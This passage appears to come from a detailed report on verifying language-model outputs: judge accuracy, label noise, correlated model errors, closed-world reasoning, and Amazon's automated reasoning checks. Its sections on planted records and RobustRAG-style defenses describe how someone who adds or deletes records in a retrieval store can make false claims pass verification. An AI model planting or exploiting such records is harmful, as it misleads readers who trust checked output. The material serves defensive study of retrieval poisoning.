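These figures treat human labels as correct. Seo and colleagues collected 1,749 benchmark items and reviewed by hand 344 where a model's verdict differed from the label but its reasoning seemed sound. They concluded that 117 items had the wrong label and another 159 were ambiguous. In one ambiguous case, the judge had to know that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United. Two annotators reviewed each of the 344 items, and their first-round classifications matched only 52.4% of the time.

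Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous items raised o1's score from 72.7 to 85.4. The cleaning may have favored the judges somewhat, because it began with items where models disagreed with the label. If a human and all the models had made the same mistake on an item, nobody would have reviewed it.

Long answers are harder to label. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) studied chatbot responses to medical questions. A first group of annotators, made up of medical professionals, students in medical fields and AI researchers, marked the sections they judged to contain errors, as did GPT-5. Medical experts or professional fact-checkers then settled the disagreements. By their decisions, a typical first-round annotator had found only about 20% of the errors, while GPT-5 had found 71% by the experts' standard and 80% by the fact-checkers'.

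How reliable GPT-5 appeared depended heavily on the choice of labels. About 90% of its flags were correct according to the final decisions, but only 2% were correct if the researchers relied on sections where all the first-round annotators agreed. The final decisions are also open to dispute. When two medical experts reviewed the same section, they agreed in 92 of 114 cases, and two fact-checkers agreed in 137 of 203. The reviewers had also read comments explaining the suspected errors, which could have persuaded them of nonexistent errors.

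Agreement was much higher in Min and colleagues' study, at 88% to 96%. Their annotators had an easier task because they received claims already separated and compared them with one encyclopedia. Clear claims and a fixed source make labels more reliable, but a judge's measured accuracy is still no more precise than the labels used to measure it.

### A checker audited claim by claim

Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) audited a complete checker in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*. GPT-5.4 answered 160 cardiology questions without retrieved text. GPT-4.1-mini then split each answer into claims and compared each claim with five passages from European guidelines. GPT-5.4 rewrote any claim that GPT-4.1-mini classified as refuted by the passages. The researchers tested four ways of organizing the search and ran each three times on every question,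 for 1,920 runs in total.

The checker flagged 606 claims in its first pass. Only 284 of them contradicted the guidelines. Another 235 agreed with the guidelines and were flagged by mistake, and the remaining 87 matched another source or another version of a guideline. The system then rewrote correct claims that had been flagged, which made some of them wrong.

A doctor also reviewed 100 claims that the checker had accepted, without seeing its verdicts. The researchers estimated from this review that 3.2% of accepted claims were medically wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7% to 6.7%. The errors were small but could matter in practice. For example, one answer gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of the guideline's 170.

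At an error rate of 3.2%, about 452 of the 14,274 accepted claims would be wrong. The checker caught 284 errors, which would be about 39% of the total, though the confidence interval allows 23% to 75%. This comparison is rough because the doctor judged medical correctness and the audit judged agreement with the guidelines. The researchers' separate estimate for a single run is similar, at 36% to 41% of the errors they confirmed. That estimate may be too low, because each run appears to have started with a new answer, and a checker cannot flag an error that the answer does not contain.

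Masimov and colleagues report that only 1.7% of final answers contained a genuine error. That figure counts errors the checker was still flagging at the end, but not those it had accepted. An estimated 452 wrong claims in 1,920 runs is about one for every four answers.

### How often current models make unsupported claims

In the same study, GPT-5.4 answered the 160 questions without retrieval, and the researchers confirmed errors in its answers to 39 of them, counting all three runs. This gives a minimum error rate, but the instructions had told the model to be specific and not to hedge, which probably increased the number of errors.

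Software packages provide a cleaner test, because a package either exists or does not. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five models and found that the share of invented packages among those they mentioned ranged from 3.63% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.02% for GPT-5.4-mini. The lowest rate in an earlier study was 3.59%, for GPT-4 Turbo, so the best result has not improved.

Models can add unsupported material even when given the evidence. *Hunt Instead of Wait* (2026) had models explore databases and report what they found. It counted findings that were true but could not have been derived from the data. The average was 4.08% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 0.85% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and zero for most models.

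*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) gave 35 models long documents and asked about things that the documents did not mention. With about 32,000 tokens, GLM 4.5 did best, inventing an answer 1.19% of the time, but nearly half of the models did so more than 25% of the time. With 200,000 tokens, every model invented answers at least 10% of the time. These were trick questions, so the rates do not apply to ordinary use.

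The studies differ in whether they count questions, packages, findings or invented answers. None tests the same current model on the same questions with and without retrieval, so they do not show how much retrieval helps.

### From one claim to a whole text

Even a low error rate per claim adds up over a long text. Suppose 2% of a model's claims are unsupported and the checker misses 5% of those. The chance that any given claim is a missed error is 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, or 0.1%. If errors are independent, the chance that a text of n claims contains at least one is:

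**1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ**

This is about 3.9% for 40 claims and 33% for 400. The table compares it with the error rates Masimov and colleagues estimated for accepted claims.

| Missed errors per claim | At least one in 40 claims | At least one in 400 claims |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (invented example) | 3.9% | 33% |
| 0.7% (low end of their interval) | 24% | 94% |
| 3.2% (their estimate) | 73% | over 99.9% |

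Their model wrote from memory about dense technical guidelines, and a model with the guidelines in its prompt would probably make fewer errors. But the invented example understates how much the checker misses, which seems to have been well over 5% in their study.

The formula also gives the accuracy a checker would need. For 99% of 400-claim texts to contain no missed error, only about 0.0025% of claims can be errors that the checker misses. If 2% of claims are unsupported, the checker can miss only about one in 800 of them. Showing this with 95% confidence would require testing the checker on roughly 2,400 unsupported claims without a single miss. The test labels would have to be almost perfect, and human annotators do not agree with each other nearly that consistently.

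### Errors that the model and the judge share

The calculation makes two independence assumptions. The first is that an error in one claim doesn't change the chance of an error in another. In practice errors cluster. A model that confuses two people with the same name may get ten claims wrong at once. Clustering leaves the average number of missed errors unchanged but concentrates them in fewer texts, so the formula may overstate how many texts are affected.

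Multiplying 2% by 5% is the more dangerous use, because it assumes that the judge misses this model's errors at the same rate as it missed the errors in its test set. But models learn from much of the same text and can acquire the same misconceptions. A language model also tends to write text that it would rate as plausible, so a similar judge would often rate its mistakes as plausible too. The judge is supposed to rely on the passages, but it may use its own knowledge to fill in a missing name, date or definition. And if the same search supplied evidence to both the model and the judge, one misleading passage can lead both to the same error.

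Suppose half of the model's errors come from misconceptions the judge shares, and the judge misses 50% of those errors but only 5% of the rest. It then misses 27.5% of all errors, so 0.55% of claims are errors it misses. About 20% of 40-claim texts and 89% of 400-claim texts would contain at least one.

There is good evidence that models share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time on one benchmark, but all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. The researchers estimate that a group of n judges is equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges, where ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With ρ = 0.56, the three models are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. A group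 of ten smaller models, with ρ = 0.21, is equivalent to about 3.5.

Using a judge from another company may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more errors, but so did more accurate models in general. Hossain and colleagues found about the same correlation between leading models from different companies as between versions of Google's Gemini. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of automated judge. However, these experiments involved preferences and grading, and models might share fewer errors when a passage clearly answers the question.

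In a small test of this in the cardiology study, Masimov and colleagues asked GPT-5.4, which had written the answers, to act as a second judge with the same passages. It rejected 11 of 300 claims that the first judge had accepted, and the doctor found that three of those 11 claims were wrong. The doctor also reviewed 89 of the other 289 claims and found two errors, which suggests six or seven among the 289. The second judge therefore rejected about a third of the errors that the first had missed. The researchers suggest that combining judges could catch most of the remaining errors, but this seems too optimistic unless the system also blocks claims that the second judge calls unverifiable.

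In the invented example, an independent second judge with a 5% miss rate would reduce missed errors from 0.1% of claims to 0.005%. A second judge that catches only a third of those errors would reduce the rate to about 0.07%. It can still help decide which claims a person should review. In the cardiology study, 27% of the accepted claims that the second judge disputed were wrong, compared with about 2% of the other accepted claims.

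### What a pass establishes

A pass is only as reliable as the splitter, the search and the judge, even if the software around them is formally verified. If the clinic's report passes with the claim "The clinic enrolled 120 patients in 2024", the pass shows only that a fallible judge rated that sentence as supported by the retrieved passages.

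## What records can and cannot settle

Even if the judge never made a mistake and the search found every relevant record, a pass would prove only that the records support the claim, not that the claim is true. A failure would not prove that the claim is false or that the model invented it.

### When a record matches

A record can be wrong from the start, as in the earlier cases where the clinic's records gave 120 patients instead of 118, or it can become outdated. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) contains 185,445 claims for testing fact-checking systems and uses a June 2017 copy of Wikipedia as its record store. A claim about who holds an office can agree with that copy and be false today. *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) gives the example of a claim that 50% of a group had received a vaccine by February 1st, when the evidence puts the figure at 33% on January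 31st. A person can judge that such a jump in one day is unlikely, but a proof would need an explicit premise about how fast vaccination can proceed. Adding the date and source to the claim ("according to the January 31st figures, 33%") removes the need for that premise but tells the reader less.

Finally, the record may be about a different thing from the claim. Most people would accept a sentence about David Beckham's debut for Manchester United as evidence for the claim "David Beckham was with United", but Thorne and colleagues point out that Wikipedia has many Uniteds, including an airline. Identifiers such as patient numbers avoid this confusion inside a database, but someone still has to match the name in the text to the right identifier, and a proof has to assume that match is correct.

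### When no record matches

Raymond Reiter's *On Closed World Data Bases* (1977) describes two ways to treat a missing record. A claim that the records neither state nor imply is unknown under the open-world assumption and false under the closed-world assumption. The paper gives the example of a database of four teachers, a, b, c and d, in which a and b are recorded as teaching student B. Under the closed-world assumption, c and d do not teach B. Under the open-world assumption, it is unknown whether they do, because there is no entry either way.

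Reiter thought the closed-world assumption reasonable for most databases of his time. An airline lists all its flights, so if no entry shows flight 103 connecting Vancouver with Toulouse, the flight doesn't connect them. Listing every negative fact would be impractical because negative facts usually far outnumber positive ones. But he stressed that the assumption presumes complete knowledge of the subject.

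Neither assumption suits a checker for general prose. Under the open-world assumption, the checker could never confirm from an empty table that something did not happen. Under the closed-world assumption, it would call the clinic director's remark about the best year false just because nobody recorded it.

The closed-world assumption can make consistent records contradictory. Suppose a note reads "either patient 14 or patient 15 had a reaction." The records don't prove that patient 14 had one, so under the assumption that claim is false. The claim about patient 15 is false for the same reason, and together these two conclusions contradict the note. Reiter showed that this cannot happen in a consistent database where no entry or rule offers a choice between two positive facts. Ordinary tables meet that condition, but free-text notes often don't.

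### The empty table of reactions

The third claim in the clinic's report is "None of them had a serious reaction", where "them" means the patients enrolled in 2024. Write E(x) for "x enrolled in 2024", R(x) for "x had a serious reaction", and T(x) for "the table lists a serious reaction for x". The claim is:

**for every x, if E(x) then not R(x)**

The most that the table can establish is:

**for every x, if E(x) then not T(x)**

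To get from the table to the claim, a proof needs a further premise:

**for every x, if E(x) and R(x) then T(x)**

This premise is that the table lists every enrolled patient who had a serious reaction. The claim follows from it in one step, but without it the empty table is compatible with any number of reactions. The checker must also look at rows after 2024, since a patient who enrolled in December could have reacted in January.

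Matching the two tables requires other assumptions. *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory* (Reiter, 1981) lists two besides the closed-world assumption: the individuals in the database are the only ones that exist, and different names refer to different individuals. If the clinic gave one patient two numbers, its 120 entries represent 119 people, and a search by enrollment number may miss a reaction that a nurse filed under the patient's other number.

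The table cannot establish that it is complete, because a complete table can look identical to one from which someone omitted a reaction. That premise has to come from another source, such as an audit of how staff report reactions, and it becomes part of the trusted base. A more cautious report could say "The clinic's table lists no serious reactions among these patients." That sentence can be true even if the table is incomplete, but many readers will take it to mean that no serious reactions occurred.

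### Declaring part of the records complete

A store does not have to be complete about everything to support a negative claim. Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023), in *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*, survey methods for declaring which parts are complete. They compare the actual store K with an ideal store Kⁱ that contains every true statement on the subject. For a query σ, such as "everyone Marie Curie advised", K is complete if both stores give the same answer:

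**σ(K) = σ(Kⁱ)**

A completeness statement specifies that a store contains every true answer to one query, while facts may still be missing elsewhere. If the list of people Curie advised is complete and Louis de Broglie isn't on it, a checker can refute the claim that she advised him. It still can't refute a claim about an award that the store doesn't mention. A statement can also specify how many answers there should be. In the survey's example, Curie received 37 awards and the store lists two, or about 5% of them.

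A statement that a list is complete has a clear meaning for a well-defined category, such as the member states of the United Nations, but not for a vague one. Razniewski and colleagues ask what a complete list of Albert Einstein's hobbies would contain. He played the violin, but it is unclear whether going for a walk or eating chocolate should count.

A record can refute a claim without being a complete list if only one answer is possible. A person has one birthplace, so a record that Curie was born in Warsaw refutes the claim that she was born in Paris. But a person can hold two citizenships, so Thorne and colleagues told their annotators that "Shakira is a Colombian singer" does not refute "Shakira is Canadian".

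Most large stores have few completeness statements, so researchers also try to infer completeness. A common rule is that if a store gives at least one answer of a certain kind for a person, it gives all of them. Razniewski and colleagues report that this is often true, but it fails in their example. The store lists two awards for Curie and omits her Nobel Prize in Chemistry, so the rule would wrongly refute the claim that she won it. A method that combined several such signals scored an F1 of at least 90% for nine of ten kinds of fact. The exception was marriage, because it is hard to predict whether someone has had more spouses than the store lists.

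Another approach estimates how many records are missing by adapting a method for counting fish. A biologist marks seven fish and releases them. If 40% of the next day's catch have marks, the pond contains about 7 / 0.4, or roughly 17 fish. The pond in the survey's example actually held 18. That estimate is close enough for a population count, but a single unrecorded reaction would make a claim of "none" false. Such estimates can help a clinic decide whether to vouch for its table, but they can't replace a proof's premise that the table is complete.

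### "Not enough information"

Fact-checking datasets usually follow the open-world assumption and have a separate verdict for claims that the records cannot settle. FEVER's annotators could label a claim as supported, refuted or "not enough info". They were to choose the last if no amount of information in Wikipedia could settle the claim, so a claim with this label may be true or false.

In practice, the label also depends on how well someone searched. Annotators were advised to spend no more than two or three minutes on each claim, and they worked from the introductory sections of Wikipedia pages. For a sample of claims, other annotators searched all of Wikipedia with no suggested time limit. Measured against their results, the first group had found only 72% of the relevant sentences. Many of the missing sentences were redundant, such as film listings that support "Akshay Kumar is an actor",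 and the researchers found only four wrong labels among the 227 they reviewed. But if only one sentence supports a claim, an annotator who misses it will label the claim "not enough info" instead of "supported".

An automated checker has the same difficulty. Claims with this label have no evidence attached, so Thorne and colleagues trained their system by pairing each claim with a sentence from a similar page or a random one. The system could learn to recognize that a particular sentence does not settle a claim, which does not establish that nothing in the store does. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) describes records that a search engine cannot retrieve because of how it represents them numerically. The model that writes the answer receives no signal that anything is missing and relies on what it learned in training.

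AVeriTeC contains 4,568 real claims that 50 fact-checking organizations had investigated. It has a fourth verdict for conflicting evidence and for claims that mislead by leaving out context. Its annotators' searches were meant to return only documents published before the claim, but the date filter was imperfect. In the test set, 62% of claims are refuted and only 6.2% lack enough evidence. Journalists tend to investigate claims that look false or misleading, so these proportions are a poor guide to text from a language model. In a report about a small clinic, public records would probably leave a far larger share of the claims unsettled.

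### Records that are complete by authority

Some official records help create the facts they contain. A section of a statute exists because a legislature enacted it, and a case number exists because a court assigned it. But a patient's reaction happens whether or not a nurse writes it down. A missing entry is therefore usually stronger evidence that a statute section or case number does not exist than that a reaction did not happen.

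| Store | What could make it complete | What a missing entry would then prove |
|---|---|---|
| Official statute book | The legislature's enactments define its contents | No such section was in force on that date |
| Court docket | The court numbers and lists every case | The court has no public case with that number |
| Citation index | The index covers every issue of certain journals | Those journals did not publish the article |
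| Clinic's reaction table | Staff follow a rule to record every reaction | No patient had a reaction |
| News archive | Nothing | Nothing about whether an event happened |

Even official records have gaps, such as sealed cases, delays and clerical errors. A citation index lists articles published elsewhere, so it is complete only for the journals and years it covers. If a model cites an article from a journal outside that list, the article's absence from the index doesn't show that it is invented.

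Invented citations are the easiest fabrications to prove. A reference to a court case gives a court, a number and the names of the parties, which a program can look up exactly. If the docket is complete and has no such number, the reference is false. The model may have copied the mistake from a document rather than fabricated the reference, but a checker should reject it either way. An exact lookup will also reject a reference that gets one digit of a real case's number wrong, so it can't distinguish a typing error from an invention.

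Given a complete docket, a system could prove that every case cited in a text exists, but looking up a case would not prove that it supports what the text says about it. Whether it does depends on what the court's opinion means, so it must be judged like any other claim checked against a passage.

### When records disagree

Suppose again that two of the clinic's documents disagree about 2024, with 120 patients in the enrollment table and 118 in the annual report. The records support the claim of 120 and also refute it. The logician Nuel Belnap proposed a logic with four values that has room for this case:

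| | No record refutes the claim | A record refutes the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **A record supports the claim** | supported | both |
| **No record supports the claim** | neither | refuted |

A system that scores only support can't distinguish the two cells in the top row, so it passes the claim of 120 either way. Averaging over a whole answer also hides refuted claims. In an example from Koomullil, who builds a certificate on these four values, a medical recommendation has a support score of 95%. One of its claims is that the patient's kidney function is within the range for a drug, but the drug's official label, which the system has retrieved, contradicts this. The refuted claim barely affects the score, even though it may be the most important one in the recommendation.

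A system that counts evidence against a claim can still hide a conflict between records if it combines all the evidence into one number. *AMREx* (2024) describes a checker that gives each piece of evidence +1 if it entails the claim and −1 if it does not. The checker averages these scores and labels results in the middle of the range "not enough info". One record for the claim and one against it average to zero, so the checker reports a lack of evidence when the two records actually disagree.

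Conflicts are especially harmful in a formal system, because a contradiction in classical logic implies every statement. If a store contains both conflicting enrollment totals for a year and a rule that each year has only one total, a prover could derive that a new referral rule caused the rise, or that it didn't. Belnap's logic keeps a contradiction about enrollment from affecting unrelated claims. It cannot determine which record is right, and the newer one may be a correction of the older.

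### Planted records

Anyone who can add records to the store can change which claims it supports. Let S be the store and c a false claim that S does not support. If an attacker adds a record stating c, the enlarged store S ∪ {c} supports c, and a proof of this is valid. Neither the judge nor the proof checker has made an error, but the false claim still reaches the reader, who has more reason to believe it because it passed a check.

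If the proof relies on a statement that the records are complete, an attacker can also make a false claim provable by deleting a record. For example, removing the only row from a reaction table makes "None of them had a serious reaction" provable. Access controls and signatures can help establish who changed a record, but not whether the change was correct.

### Outvoting planted records

When many documents address the same question, a system can limit the influence of each one. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents a defense called RobustRAG that does this. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means putting search results into the model's prompt. Normally the model reads all the passages together, and one malicious passage can change the whole answer. RobustRAG has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the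 answers.

For multiple-choice questions, RobustRAG takes a vote among the answers from each passage. Suppose an attacker controls one of ten passages. If seven of the other nine lead to answer A and two lead to B, the attacker can raise B to only three votes. The winner is safe whenever its lead among the other passages is larger than the number the attacker controls. For other questions, one version of RobustRAG counts keywords across the answers and has the model write a final answer from the frequent ones. Another adds up the probabilities that the model gives each possible next token after reading each passage. Both versions limit the influence of any single passage. A separate program can often work out every answer that an attacker could cause and record the score of the worst one.

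The method guarantees that the score for a given question will not fall below a certain value, whatever the attacker writes in a fixed number of passages. This holds even if the attacker knows exactly how the defense works. Xiang and colleagues tested the method on 100 questions from each question set and 50 biographies, with one malicious passage out of ten. The ranges below cover two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, and the different versions of the method.

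| Task | Score without an attack | Guaranteed score under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions on recent news | 78–81% | 69–71% |
| Short answers on recent news | 61–71% | 31–38% |
| Short answers to general questions | 53–62% | 26–36% |
| Biographies, graded 0–100 by a model | 62–71 | 39–51 |

Some of the guaranteed biography scores are estimates from a sample of possible answers. In tests with two real attacks, attackers got the answer they wanted in 37% to 100% of cases without the defense and in at most 15% with it. The guarantee no longer holds when five of the ten passages are malicious, because benign passages with useful information can no longer outnumber them.

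This is a proof about generated text, but it falls far short of showing that the text contains no fabricated claims. A short answer counts as correct if it contains the expected answer, so a response could meet the standard and still include an invented sentence. Calculating the guarantee requires the honest passages and the correct answer. Researchers have both for a test set, but nobody has them for a new question, so the system can't issue the guarantee with each answer. Honest passages may also be wrong. If ten websites copy one newspaper's error, the vote is unanimous for the wrong answer even though no attack has taken place.

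Later defenses change how the system finds the majority. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) argues that RobustRAG loses too much information when it reduces answers to keywords or token probabilities. Its system also gets a separate answer from each document, but a second model then checks pairs of answers for contradictions. The system keeps the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other, breaking ties in favor of higher-ranked documents. If the second model made no errors, this would remove every malicious document as long as malicious documents were a minority.

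When the model is imperfect, Shen and colleagues' theorem allows at most a fifth of the documents to be malicious and limits the model's errors. For 20 documents, four of them malicious, the rate at which the model wrongly reports a contradiction between two honest answers must be below about 3%. This limit becomes stricter as the number of honest documents grows. Shen and colleagues cite an accuracy of about 91% on a standard test and 70% on a deliberately difficult one, but these figures do not establish that their model meets the limit. The theorem also applies only when the number of documents is "large enough", so they rely on experiments for small numbers.

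In *PRA-RAG*, Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) convert groups of passages into numerical vectors and choose a group near the center of the majority. They prove a limit on how far planted passages can move the result, measured as an angle between vectors, but a small angle does not guarantee a correct answer. The proof also requires more than half of the possible groups to be free of planted passages. If two of ten passages are planted, groups of two meet this condition (28 of 45 are free of planted passages), but groups of three do not (56 of 120). In an experiment with 20% of passages planted, the system answered 71% of questions correctly and the attack succeeded 1% of the time, but the proof does not guarantee these rates. In *RAGSentinel*, Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026) use a model's internal values to find documents that differ from the majority, and report low attack success even when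 the attacker knows the whole method.

All of these defenses need an honest majority of sources, which many important records don't have. The clinic has only one enrollment table, so if someone alters it, no other copy can outvote the change. A vote can also reject a correct record. If the clinic publishes a correction this morning and nine older pages still give the previous figure, a vote can't distinguish the correction from an attack.

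## Translating sentences into logic

A language model that judges whether a passage supports a claim has to understand both and then reason correctly from one to the other. Logic software can do the reasoning if someone first translates the passage and the claim into formulas. Several recent systems use a language model for this translation, which researchers call autoformalization. The resulting proof is real, but it covers only the formulas and does not show that they translate the text correctly.

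### How a program decides what follows

A claim follows from a set of premises if no possible situation makes the premises true and the claim false. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver can search for such a situation. Its input is a list of formulas about numbers and true-or-false variables, and it looks for values that make them all true at once. It can't try every number, so it chooses which basic conditions hold, such as "m > 12", and checks whether any numbers fit that choice. To test a claim, a program gives the solver the premises and the negation of the claim. The claim follows if no values satisfy them all, and any values that do are a counterexample. On hard problems the solver may run out of time before reaching a conclusion.

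With a proof assistant such as Lean, a person or a model writes the proof, and the software checks every step. Proof assistants can handle much richer mathematics than solvers, but someone has to find the proof.

Suppose an employer's handbook says that employees who have worked there for more than 12 months can take parental leave. Let m be the number of months worked, and let L mean "can take parental leave". The rule is:

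**m > 12 ⇒ L**

An employee asks, "I've been here for 18 months. Can I take parental leave?" and a chatbot answers yes. The question becomes the premise m = 18, and the answer becomes the claim L. The solver then looks for values that satisfy three formulas together:

1. m > 12 ⇒ L
2. m = 18
3. not L

Since 18 is more than 12, the rule requires L, which contradicts the third formula. No values satisfy all the formulas, so the answer follows from the rule.

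Another employee has worked there for six months, and the chatbot answers no. The rule applies only above 12 months, so with m = 6 the solver can make L either true or false, and neither a yes nor a no follows from the rule. Most readers would take the handbook to mean that *only* employees with more than 12 months can take leave. Expressing that reading requires a second rule, L ⇒ m > 12, and the translator has to decide whether to add it.

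### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a checker of this kind as part of Bedrock, its platform for building products on language models. An, Bayless and colleagues explain how it works and test it in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*.

A company uploads a policy document, such as a staff handbook. A language model goes through it in sections, picks out statements that it can express in logic, and writes variables and rules for them. If a formula is malformed, the model gets the error message and tries again. The system then combines the sections and merges variables that have similar descriptions. From one 274-page document, it produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules.

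People who know the policy can then correct the rules. The system flags unused variables and contradictory rules, restates each rule in English using fixed templates, and generates test cases. It also scores how much of the document the rules cover and how accurately they represent it, according to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*. An and colleagues think carefully reviewing every rule gives strong assurance, but acknowledge that this is hard when many complex rules interact.

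When a chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the question and answer into premises and conclusions, using the policy's variables. A solver compares the translations and counts logically equivalent formulas as agreement, even if they are written differently. The confidence score of a translated claim is the share of the three translations that imply it, and by default all three must imply it. The solver then tests the claim against the rules and reports one of seven findings. The examples in the table use the single leave rule m > 12 ⇒ L.

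| Finding | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The rules and premises imply the conclusion | "You have worked here for 18 months, so you can take leave" |
| Invalid | The rules and premises imply the opposite | "You have worked here for 18 months, but you can't take leave" |
| Satisfiable | The conclusion could be true or false | "You have worked here for 6 months, so you can't take leave" |
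| Impossible | The premises contradict the rules | A question that begins "I've worked here for 18 months and have no right to leave" |
| TranslationAmbiguous | Too few translations agree | "You have been here about a year, so you can take leave" |
| NoTranslations | The policy's variables can't express the text | "The office closes early on Fridays" |
| TooComplex | The text exceeds the system's limits | A very long answer with hundreds of connected claims |

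For a Valid finding, the system lists the rules that prove the claim, so someone can repeat the proof with other software. For a Satisfiable finding, it gives one scenario in which the claim is true and one in which it is false. A chatbot can use these scenarios to add a missing condition.

An and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a park's price list. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough to visit in the low season, and a chatbot says no. Two older models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, marked this answer correct because the usual senior price is $35.75. The solver found that the senior could pay $35.34 in total by buying $15 of park credits for $9, even though this reduces the discount.

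That result depends on how the translation treats one sentence of the policy, "A federal tax of 10% applies to the final expense." The formulas apply the tax to the amount the visitor actually spends. If it applied to the full admission fee instead, and the other rules stayed the same, the visitor would need $35.94 and the chatbot would have been right. The solver can calculate the consequences of either reading, but it can't determine which one the park meant.

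### The benchmark behind "exceeds 99% soundness"

An and colleagues report that their system "exceeds 99% soundness". Soundness in the strict sense allows no wrong approvals at all, but they use the word for a frequency:

**soundness = 1 − (wrong approvals ÷ all decisions)**

Their test began with 391 questions about 59 documents, taken from ConditionalQA, a public dataset in which many answers are correct only under stated conditions. The researchers turned the questions into 563 test answers, of which 377 were valid. They produced most of the other 186 by altering correct answers, for example by removing a condition or swapping yes and no. The system extracted the policies' rules automatically, and nobody corrected them. It judged every answer three times, for a total of 1,689 decisions.

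| Method | Valid answers approved, of 1,131 | Other answers wrongly approved, of 558 | Soundness as defined above | Share of approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's system, all three translations agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4% | 5.6% |
| Amazon's system, two of three agree | 191 | 14 | 99.2% | 6.8% |
| Amazon's system, one translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% | 7.8% |
| Language-model judges, all three agree | 366 | 30 | 98.2% | 7.6% |
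| LINC, an earlier logic-based system | 75 | 1 | 99.9% | 1.3% |

At its strictest setting, Amazon's system failed to approve 962 of the 1,131 valid answers, or 85%. An and colleagues consider this acceptable because a chatbot can revise a rejected answer or pass the question to a person, whereas a wrong approval may cause harm. They report wrong approvals as a share of all decisions because their customers want to know how often a request will lead to one.

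This measure is easy to score well on. A checker that rejected everything would get 100%, and on this test one that approved everything would get 67%. Someone reading an approved answer needs to know how often approvals are wrong, which the last column of the table puts at about one in 18. That share depends on how many of the chatbot's answers are wrong. If the system's error rates stayed the same, about 0.6% of approvals would be wrong for a chatbot that errs 5% of the time, and about 11% for one that errs half the time.

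Ten errors are also too few to establish the figure precisely. Even if all 1,689 decisions were independent, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 98.9% to 99.7%. Each answer appears three times, so the decisions were not independent and the true uncertainty is larger. An and colleagues add that mechanically altered answers may not resemble the mistakes language models make in practice.

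The 99.4% is therefore a test result, and no theorem guarantees it for the next answer. A theorem does guarantee that the solver's verdict is correct if the rules and the translation are correct. AWS makes the same distinction in its documentation, calling validation mathematically sound but warning that the translation may contain errors.

In a smaller study, people spent several hours correcting the rules extracted from an airline's refund policy. On 62 test items, wrong approvals fell from two to none, and approvals of the 44 valid answers rose from 11 to 20. An and colleagues report the absence of wrong approvals as 100% soundness. But only 18 of the items were not valid, and zero errors in 18 trials is compatible with an error rate of up to about 15%.

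Rewriting can recover some of the rejected answers. On policies from six businesses, a language model revised its answers using the system's feedback, and the share the system classified as Valid rose from 9% to 46% in three rounds. These are the system's own classifications, so they don't show how many revised answers were correct.

### What a Valid result covers

In *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (June 2026), AWS promises "up to 99% accuracy in detecting correct responses" and "provable assurance through mathematical guarantees rather than probabilistic testing". The announcement does not name the test behind the 99% figure. In An and colleagues' benchmark, the system recognized only 15% of the correct answers at its strictest setting, and 42% of its verdicts overall were right. If the advertised 99% is An and colleagues' soundness figure, "accuracy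 in detecting correct responses" is a misleading name for it, and it comes from testing.

According to AWS's documentation page *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, a Valid result covers only the parts of a text that the policy's variables capture. The page's example is the sentence "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". If the policy allows late homework with a doctor's note but has no variable for whether the note is genuine, the translation drops the word "fake", and the solver correctly proves that the student may submit late.

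The system would probably list "fake doctor's note" as untranslated text, which AWS tells customers to treat as a warning, but a developer could easily miss it. The system uses its worst finding as the overall result, but the documented ranking from worst to best does not include NoTranslations. The system also only reports findings and leaves blocking answers to the customer's software. An application that looked only for an overall result of Valid could show its users unchecked claims.

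The clinic report from the earlier sections would run into the same limits. "The clinic enrolled 120 patients in 2024" is easy to translate. "None of them had a serious reaction" is harder, because the system's formulas cannot express "for every patient", and someone would need to define a variable for the number of reactions. The riskiest claim is "A new referral rule caused the rise". With one variable for the rule and another for the rise, a model might translate the sentence as "there was a new rule and enrollment rose". If the records contain both facts, the solver will prove the formula, although nothing in the records shows that one caused the other.

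### No formula for the intended meaning

A solver can compare two formulas, but it cannot check a translation against the meaning of an English sentence, because that meaning is not available as a formula. Acar and Goldweber (2026), two researchers at AWS, write in *Safe Autoformalization*, "No proof can show that a formula captures an English sentence." An expert can write a reference formula for the solver to compare with the translation, but the proof then depends on the expert's reading of the sentence, which nobody has proved correct.

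Even in short, careful examples, the formula can fail to match the sentence. AWS expresses "has worked for more than 12 months" as tenureMonths > 12, and recommends describing tenureMonths as the number of complete months of employment. Someone employed for 12 months and two weeks has worked for more than 12 months but has completed only 12, so the formula excludes someone the sentence includes.

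An and colleagues' instructions for their language-model judge use the example policy "Employees with 1+ year of service get parental leave". They classify telling someone with three months' service that they get leave as Invalid. Under a plain if-then rule, the finding would be Satisfiable, because the rule does not deny leave to anyone. They read the policy as if it contained the word "only", as most people would, but the solver can't check that judgment about English.

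### Comparing translations with one another

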